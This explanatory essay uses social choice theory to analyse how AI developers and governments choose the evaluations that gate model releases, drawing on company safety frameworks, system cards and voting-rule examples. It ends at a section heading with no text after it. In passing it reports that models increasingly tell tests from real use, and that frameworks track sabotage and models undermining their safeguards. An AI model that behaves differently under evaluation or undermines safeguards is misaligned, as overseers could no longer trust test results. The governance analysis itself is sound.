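# Choosing which evaluations gate an AI model release, as a collective decision

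## What a release gate is and why choosing its tests is a collective decision

A release gate is the point at which a company that has trained an AI model decides whether other people may use it, and on what terms. The company tests the model, compares the results with standards it has set, and then releases the model, releases it with restrictions, or holds it back. Some governments have begun to write parts of this process into law, but mostly the developer picks the tests, sets the pass marks and interprets the results. The decision also affects many people outside the company, both those who will use the model and those who will live with what others do with it. They disagree about what the company should test for and how safe the model must be. Social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many people's judgments into one decision, is a natural tool for such disagreements.

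### From training to release

The fullest public account of the process is usually the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and is a reasonable guide to the steps.

Anthropic starts testing a model before its training ends, using several snapshots taken along the way. One is a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers cannot measure a model's virology knowledge if it refuses to answer.

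In some capability tests, the model works through a set of tasks and software scores the results. Others need people. In an uplift trial, testers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful behaviour or harmful help out of the model, and rate what they get. Anthropic's biology and chemistry red-teamers rated the same model on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

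The next tests cover the safeguards, which for Fable 5.1 include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Testers check whether the classifiers cover the right requests, whether a determined user can get around them, and how often they block something harmless. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, but outside evaluators also tested different versions of the model, and their findings informed the launch decision.

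Finally, the company writes up its assessment and decides on the release. Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Fable 5.1 went to everyone, with extra blocks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser blocks and is for vetted people and organisations.

### Tests that gate and tests that are only reported

Only some of those tests could have changed the terms of release. A gating evaluation is one whose result can delay, restrict or stop a release. The gating evaluations chosen for a release make up its suite.

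For example, two long virology tasks in Anthropic's suite test whether the model can plan, from start to finish, how someone would acquire a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Along with other evidence, those scores supported the judgment that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic's term for being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic responds to that judgment with classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the model. A score of 0.79 would probably have led to the same safeguards, because Anthropic had already treated earlier and generally weaker models as CB-1 out of caution.

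In the same document, Anthropic also reports results from multilingual question sets and from automated interviews about the model's own welfare, but its summary does not tie either one to a threshold or safeguard.

A gate can also delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development and release of its Astra model because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model came out on 3 September. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had become the company's first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before release and planned to give a group of testers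 first access to the most advanced security work.

How a developer responds to an uncertain test result matters as much as how it responds to a clear one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

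### Four choices inside one gate

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems (2023)* identifies value judgments in two parts of an evaluation, choosing which harms to measure and deciding which results count as "safe enough". For a release gate, people must also decide how to combine the results of several tests and who has the final say.

Two people with a stake in the same release can want different tests for reasons that both seem reasonable. A hypothetical official responsible for biosecurity at a health ministry would fill the suite with virology tasks, expert red-teaming on weapons, and attempts to break the safeguards, because one success by one malicious user could be a catastrophe. The hypothetical head of a crisis line for teenagers would choose long conversations with users who are thinking about suicide, tests on eating disorders, and the same tests repeated in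 the languages callers speak. Each case would do less harm than a biological attack, but the crisis line can expect cases every night.

Suppose the company has run three tests, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. The model gets 0.95 for refusing to help with pathogens, 0.90 for resisting attempts to break its safeguards and 0.60 for conversations about suicide. The pass mark is 0.80.

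- With only the official's two tests in the suite, the model passes.
- With all three tests and an all-must-pass rule, under which failing any one test blocks release, the model fails.
- With all three tests and an averaging rule, under which a good result can make up for a bad one, the model scores about 0.82 and passes.
- If the company lowers the mark on the suicide test to 0.55, the model passes under either rule.

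The model behaves the same way in all four cases. Who decides also matters, most of all when people can disagree about what a result means. For example, on a test of running covert influence campaigns, Anthropic's helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models already score near its ceiling) and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are sensible, but a different decision-maker could have accepted them and still treated the threshold as crossed.

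This is why Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, separate two decisions. They want stakeholders to agree on metrics and thresholds at the start of development. They add that a second collective decision may be needed, once the results are in, on whether the model has met the thresholds.

Well-informed developers also come to different conclusions about the same kind of risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies had different models and both were preparing for expected stock market listings.

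Part of choosing tests is a job for experts. Whether a virology test measures anything relevant to a real weapon is a question for virologists, and a public vote would not help much. But expertise in virology does not settle how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against a steady number of harmed teenagers. There is also a practical reason to ask more people: a more diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make this argument about human feedback in training in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*. Bachmann and colleagues accept that many affected people are not experts, and suggest giving them time to learn and deliberate, or letting advocacy groups and regulators represent them.

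### Voters, options, ballots and rules

Social choice theory describes any collective decision with four terms. The voters are whoever supplies the judgments, and the options are what they judge. A ballot records one voter's judgment and can be a ranking, a set of scores, or an approval ballot, which marks every option the voter supports. The aggregation rule turns the ballots into an outcome.

The choice of rule can affect the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C, which here stand for three candidate tests for one free place in a suite.

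| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, is based on head-to-head contests, which form a cycle here: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, A's win over B, so B wins. Each of the three tests therefore wins under one of the rules, with the same votes.

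### People as voters, tests as voters

The word "voter" has two quite different uses in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Sometimes the voters are people, such as the biosecurity official and the crisis-line director, and the options are tests. They choose a suite of tests or a threshold by voting.

Sometimes the tests are the voters and the models are the options, and each test ranks the models by their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) ranks systems across many tasks this way, instead of averaging their scores as is usual. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats different measurements as the voters. On a set of formal logic questions, accuracy ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, response time puts Qwen1.5 first, and the length measure puts GPT-3.5 first.

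A release gate often involves only one model, so a test has nothing to rank. Its pass or fail result is closer to an approval ballot. In this analogy, requiring the model to pass every test gives each test a veto.

The two uses fit together in sequence. People choose which tests get a vote, and then the tests vote on the model.

### Criteria for judging a rule

Social choice theorists compare rules by checking them against criteria. Seven of them matter for release gates.

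- Equal treatment of voters: if two voters swap ballots, the outcome stays the same.
- Equal treatment of options: if two options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the outcome.
- Respect for unanimity: if every voter prefers A to B, the outcome does not favour B over A.
- No dictator: no single voter's preferences settle the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants.
- Independence from irrelevant options: whether A finishes above B depends only on how the voters compare A with B, whatever they think of C.
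- Proportionality: a group of like-minded voters has influence over the outcome in line with its size.
- Resistance to strategic voting: no voter can get a result he or she likes better by misreporting what he or she thinks.

Independence often fails in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by averaging their ranks on accuracy, time and length. Then they added a sixteenth, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. Adding it reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, though neither model had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

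The criteria also mean different things depending on whether the voters are people or tests. Equal treatment is a moral demand when the voters are people, although Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it always fits even then, since an AI system may affect some people far more than others. When the voters are tests, equal treatment is only a design choice, because giving a virology test half weight does not wrong the test. Proportionality protects minorities among people, but among tests it could reward whoever added five near-identical coding benchmarks to the suite.

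Strategic voting changes the most when the voters are tests. A test can't lie about its ranking as a person can, but a developer can raise a model's rank on a test by training it on that test's questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats this as bribing a voter and calculates how many bribes a model needs to reach first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would have to train on 13 tasks if models were ranked by their plain average, and on 22 if they were ranked by how often they beat other models.

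### How much of this theory is about release gates

Very little research addresses how to choose release tests collectively, and Bachmann and colleagues come closest. They treat permission to deploy as a collective decision. They compare choosing a small set of metrics to electing a committee, and they match choosing a numerical threshold with median-based rules, which limit the influence of extreme or tactical votes. They describe choosing metrics and thresholds together, ideally with guarantees of fairness, as an open problem. They do not propose a finished procedure or test any.

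Two other works from 2026 address related questions. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries (2026)* starts from the checks that AI systems go through before release. Stakeholders can only accept or reject each proposed deployment, which may be a random mixture of several configurations. An algorithm searches for a deployment that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options deserve society's consent. They give three grounds for refusing it: too few people support the option, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option is available. In one of their datasets, people ranked AI-written answers to ethical prompts and flagged unacceptable ones. In 50 of 319 cases, simple majority approval let through at least one answer that a like-minded minority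 could have blocked with veto power proportional to its size. Their options are answers, policies and political candidates, and they did not study a release gate.

Most of the remaining work concerns leaderboards, elected committees or public budgets, and it applies to gates only by analogy. A leaderboard ranks models, but the top model may still be too dangerous to release. *Pluralistic Leaderboards (2026)* applies proportionality so that large groups of users with shared tastes are fairly represented in the ranking, whereas a gate aims to keep harmful models away from all users. Committees are a closer match for test suites, since both require choosing a limited number of members to cover many concerns, although a gating evaluation often has a veto, which a bad committee member rarely has. Budgets fit well in one respect, since tests require different amounts of money and expert time.

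## How AI companies choose their gating evaluations now

Each of the leading AI companies has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. A few senior people at each company apply the framework, and none of the companies puts its choice of gating evaluations to a vote. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in which hazards they cover and how openly they describe who decides.

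### Which hazards are on the lists

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One is for AI that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and another is for AI that could replace the few experts able to develop a new one. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on. The fourth is for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI, although Anthropic currently tests this only for AI research.

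OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the widest list of risks. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

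| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No, removed in 2026 | Under research | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No, removed in 2025 | Yes, as exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their operators | Yes | Under research | Yes, at a lower level of harm |

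The table shows OpenAI's main framework only; a second document, written for legal purposes, adds to the list.

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at different companies. At Anthropic, it does not block a release by itself. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For sabotage, it promises mainly to publish its assessment of the risk.

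The lists also leave out some of what the companies test. This policy has no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 extra cybersecurity blocks. The four thresholds also don't include the one for harmful manipulation that Anthropic considered when it tested Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it gives highest priority, and uses separate documents for other harms and for legal requirements that go further.

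### How a hazard gets on the list

Of the three companies, only OpenAI states general criteria in its framework. Google DeepMind picks the domains where it thinks severe risks are most likely to arise, drawing on its lists of risks, its staff and outside research. Anthropic gives no criteria in its policy but promises to explain them in the risk reports it publishes every few months.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. The nuclear example comes from OpenAI's own reasoning, and the other examples are illustrations.

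| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | A harm that would struggle to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | A general worry that AI will make people less wise |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Help with nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study outside classified settings |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Bad medical advice that kills a few dozen people |
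| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Biased screening of job applicants, which older software already did |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | A slow loss of trust in elections |

This is an all-must-pass rule applied to hazards, so a hazard that fails any one criterion doesn't become a tracked category. OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and says it will prioritize them in its research, but it doesn't give them a tracked category. Under an averaging rule, their extreme severity could have made up for their poor measurability.

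Requiring hazards to be measurable makes some sense, because a test that does not track the harm is a bad reason to stop a release. But it also favours hazards that already have good tests. OpenAI's answer is a second list of "research categories", where it works on better tests and clearer accounts of how the harm could happen. A hazard can move from there to the tracked list. Until then it has no threshold of its own, though it may still affect safeguards. For instance, if a tracked model turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that they hold up anyway.

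The fifth criterion rules out many slower harms. For example, the director of a teenage crisis line from the previous section wanted long test conversations about suicide. Across a very large number of users, bad answers might conceivably contribute to thousands of deaths, which would satisfy the severity criterion. But the deaths would come one at a time, and the developer could correct the model after the first cases. OpenAI studies emotional well-being, but outside this framework.

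A reasonable argument for the filter is that a company can fix a slow harm after release but can't undo a pandemic, so it should save its strongest measure for preventing pandemics. The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody will notice the slow harm and act on it.

### Categories that came and went

The lists have changed quite often. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions and that the category does not meet its criteria, but it did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and split up an older category, "model autonomy". Self-improvement became a tracked category, while acting independently over long periods and self-replication went to the research list because OpenAI thought its accounts of how they would cause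 harm were not mature enough.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite, announcing a new threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The two companies don't seem to disagree much about the facts. Google DeepMind also notes that manipulation would do its harm relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. It treats these as reasons against very costly security measures, whereas under OpenAI's fifth criterion slow, remediable harm is a reason to leave a category out altogether.

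Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy in February 2026, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the new policy, but they suggest that Anthropic may have come to see catastrophe from these sources as unlikely. The same revision added sabotage by AI systems to the risks the policy covers.

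New laws have brought some categories back. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

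Being on this second list does not guarantee that a risk gets a gating evaluation. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. Monitoring may well be more practical, but it can only catch an influence campaign once it has started and can't hold up the release.

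### Who chooses, who advises and who decides

In the terms of social choice theory, the voters in these decisions are executives. Everyone else advises, or can step in under certain conditions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the tests | In-house experts | In-house team; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more | In-house teams, with outside experts as needed |
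| Advises | Staff reviewers and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Framework does not specify |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Launch Review forum |
| Can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one kind of case | Board; its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions | Framework does not specify |
| Outside veto | None | None | None |

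Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance and have its board approve them. It stopped in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. Now its experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic provides no rule for a disagreement between the two, so it is unclear whether each has a veto or the chief executive can overrule the officer, who would then be only an adviser.

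At OpenAI, a team builds automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory trials. It then recommends what to do. The recommendation doesn't need majority support, because the chair makes any final decision on the group's behalf.

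OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can reject its recommendation or decide without one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Without the board's power to reverse decisions, the arrangement would fail the "no dictator" criterion, since one person's preference would settle the outcome whatever the advisers thought. Giving one person this much power isn't necessarily wrong, because companies usually make one person answerable for big decisions, and the criterion was made for voters with an equal claim to be heard. But the advisers' diversity of opinion, which OpenAI gives as a purpose of the group, only matters to the extent that the chief executive listens.

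Google DeepMind assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that its framework does not name. Google (2026) gives some detail in its report on responsible AI, which says that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside a council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The framework's section on governance is one paragraph long. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds little external accountability, though it considers the new version an improvement overall.

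People outside the companies can sometimes test a model or receive information about it, but they can't block its release. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for outside review. A reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the risk report and publishes a critique of its reasoning. Anthropic must arrange this only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewer may receive the report after the two executives have approved it, and then has 30 days to respond, so the critique can arrive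 too late to affect the decision. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier.

### Anthropic's change from triggers to reports

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy required certain protections once a model reached a certain capability. The company implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it could not put those protections in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, ended this arrangement. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the remaining risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it.

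The stronger protections that higher thresholds used to require are now mostly recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It has also published a roadmap of safety goals and will publicly grade its own progress on them.

The reports come out on a schedule, and a new model does not need its own, so tests are less closely tied to releases. However, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

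Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if it stopped while less careful companies went on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A second argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to take very expensive measures or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the most demanding security standards can't currently be met at all, and acknowledges that giving up the implied promise to pause is the biggest change.

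The measurements had also become less clear, and a threshold works badly as a trigger when nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's rewritten policy and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals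 and judges its own progress. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They suggest some easy additions, such as requiring the board to sign off on models above a certain capability.

In April 2026, version 3.2 addressed a small part of this criticism by giving more power to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick friendly ones. Anthropic also excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal ties to anyone there. The trust has a say over the substance of a report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its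 models add little to the risk that other companies already create. Both the trust and the board must then approve the report.

### When a competitor is less careful

All three companies allow for comparisons of this kind. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

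Google DeepMind compares its model with other public models as part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable, not under a special clause. The reasoning is that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if the others are similarly capable and have few protections.

This reasoning is sound for a single release, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a poorly protected model, strict limits on a second model protect fewer people. But if several companies reason this way, safeguards can keep getting weaker. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first company could lower its safeguards to 4, provided that this added little to the overall risk. If the weakest company then fell to 1, there would be room for another cut. Each cut could look small because the baseline was getting worse. The clause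 requires a company to stay ahead of the weakest one, but that doesn't keep safeguards strong when the weakest company's get worse.

Anthropic has changed how its rules take account of competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version made this easier, requiring only that a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Both versions started from a high standard and allowed exceptions, but since version 3.0 Anthropic has started from a lower standard and committed to a higher one in certain circumstances.

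Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations involving models that cross its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Each competitor with such a model therefore has a veto over the second promise, which no longer applies if even one of them cannot make the argument.

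That leaves out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that situation too, but has not promised one. It promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better protection that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, though not necessarily to delay a release for it.

### Acting on an uncertain result

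On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, as defined in its framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI considered these results together with expert assessments and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, while it was still testing the model.

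OpenAI had described this approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. As a precaution, it had treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, much as a voting rule might break ties in favor of caution. In Astra's case the caution proved justified, because OpenAI had classed the model as Critical by its release in September.

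Companies don't always take this approach to inconclusive results. Anthropic took it with earlier models' biological weapons evaluations, but not with Mythos 5.1's inconclusive score on manipulation. Companies usually leave decisions about inconclusive results to people who also want to release the model.

OpenAI's response was more limited than its 2025 framework might suggest. The framework's guideline for Critical cyber capability is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI introduced stricter security, extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. This fits the guideline if the new controls met the Critical standard, or if the halt applies only when OpenAI finds that a model is Critical,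 not when it "cannot rule out" that it is. OpenAI did not say which reading it had adopted.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares 12 companies' safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Each company's overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts.

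| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that uses the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so a large part of the gap comes from practices that at least one company already follows. The largest difference is in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without any new science.

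Two of the companies' weakest areas directly affect which tests they choose. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, so there is no clear way to add a hazard that isn't already on a list. Almost none described a process for asking outsiders, including the public, how much risk is acceptable.

The ranking at the top shouldn't be taken too seriously. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and only because of its governance score. Governance makes up a quarter of the total. If it made up less than about a fifth, with the other three parts still weighted equally, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, OpenAI would score about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment, and published their reasons for every score so that others can disagree. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework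 of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third.

The scores are also somewhat out of date, because they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and Google DeepMind's addition of its short governance section. A more basic limitation is that the researchers scored only what companies had promised in writing, not whether the promises were good or were kept. A developer could get a good mark for defining a threshold much too high to catch anything dangerous. It could also fail to keep a promise. For example, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

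## How governments and standards bodies choose tests now

Governments and standards bodies have started to make some of the choices that AI companies used to make alone, and their methods vary widely. Under one American programme, a single official decides which models need a closer look. The European Union took comments from nearly a thousand participants for its code of practice. International standards committees spend a long time looking for wording that nobody strongly opposes, and then countries vote on it.

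In the US, the UK and the EU, only the European Commission has an explicit legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market for safety reasons. Even in the EU, the developer picks most of the tests.

| Body or rule | Who takes part | How they reach a decision | What comes out | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials, with developers helping to design the voluntary part | The director of the National Security Agency decides | A secret threshold for cyber capability | No |
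| California's SB 53 | State legislators, then each developer | Ordinary legislation | A duty to publish a safety framework and test summaries | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 participants | Independent chairs write the text after comments | Four risks that developers must assess | The code can't, but the Commission can |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff, developers and other partners | Cooperation | Best practice | No |
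| European and international standards committees | National delegations | Consensus, then a vote by countries | Voluntary standards | Not directly |
| AILuminate, an industry benchmark | A working group of companies, academics and others | Discussion in the group | Twelve hazard categories and five grades | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not announced |

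### One official and a secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on testing models deals with only one hazard, cyberattacks. The order gave three departments 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

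The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes the final determination. The director has to consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but they have no vote. NIST helps design the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it about the determination.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

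None of this can stop a release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section of the order to create a licensing requirement. The benchmark is a mild gating evaluation for developers that take part, because a high score can delay early access by up to a month, but other developers face no delay. In practice, companies may feel less free to decline. TechTarget raises this doubt about vendors that want government contracts, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by a substantial new system for reviewing models before release.

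*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point, since "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it, but the federation takes it to cover both. The federation also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

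The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would probably catch more technical errors, though it would take more time. But the centres are more independent of the AI industry than of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the federation suggests, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

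The NSA director's role comes close to failing the "no dictator" criterion, but this is less worrying because the designation has only a small effect on a release. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, but it also prevents outside security researchers from checking whether the questions measure anything useful.

The federal government also has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the government's testing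 before deployment.

In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may well speed up decisions, but it would put the testers closer to people with a political interest in the results.

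### California leaves the tests to the developer

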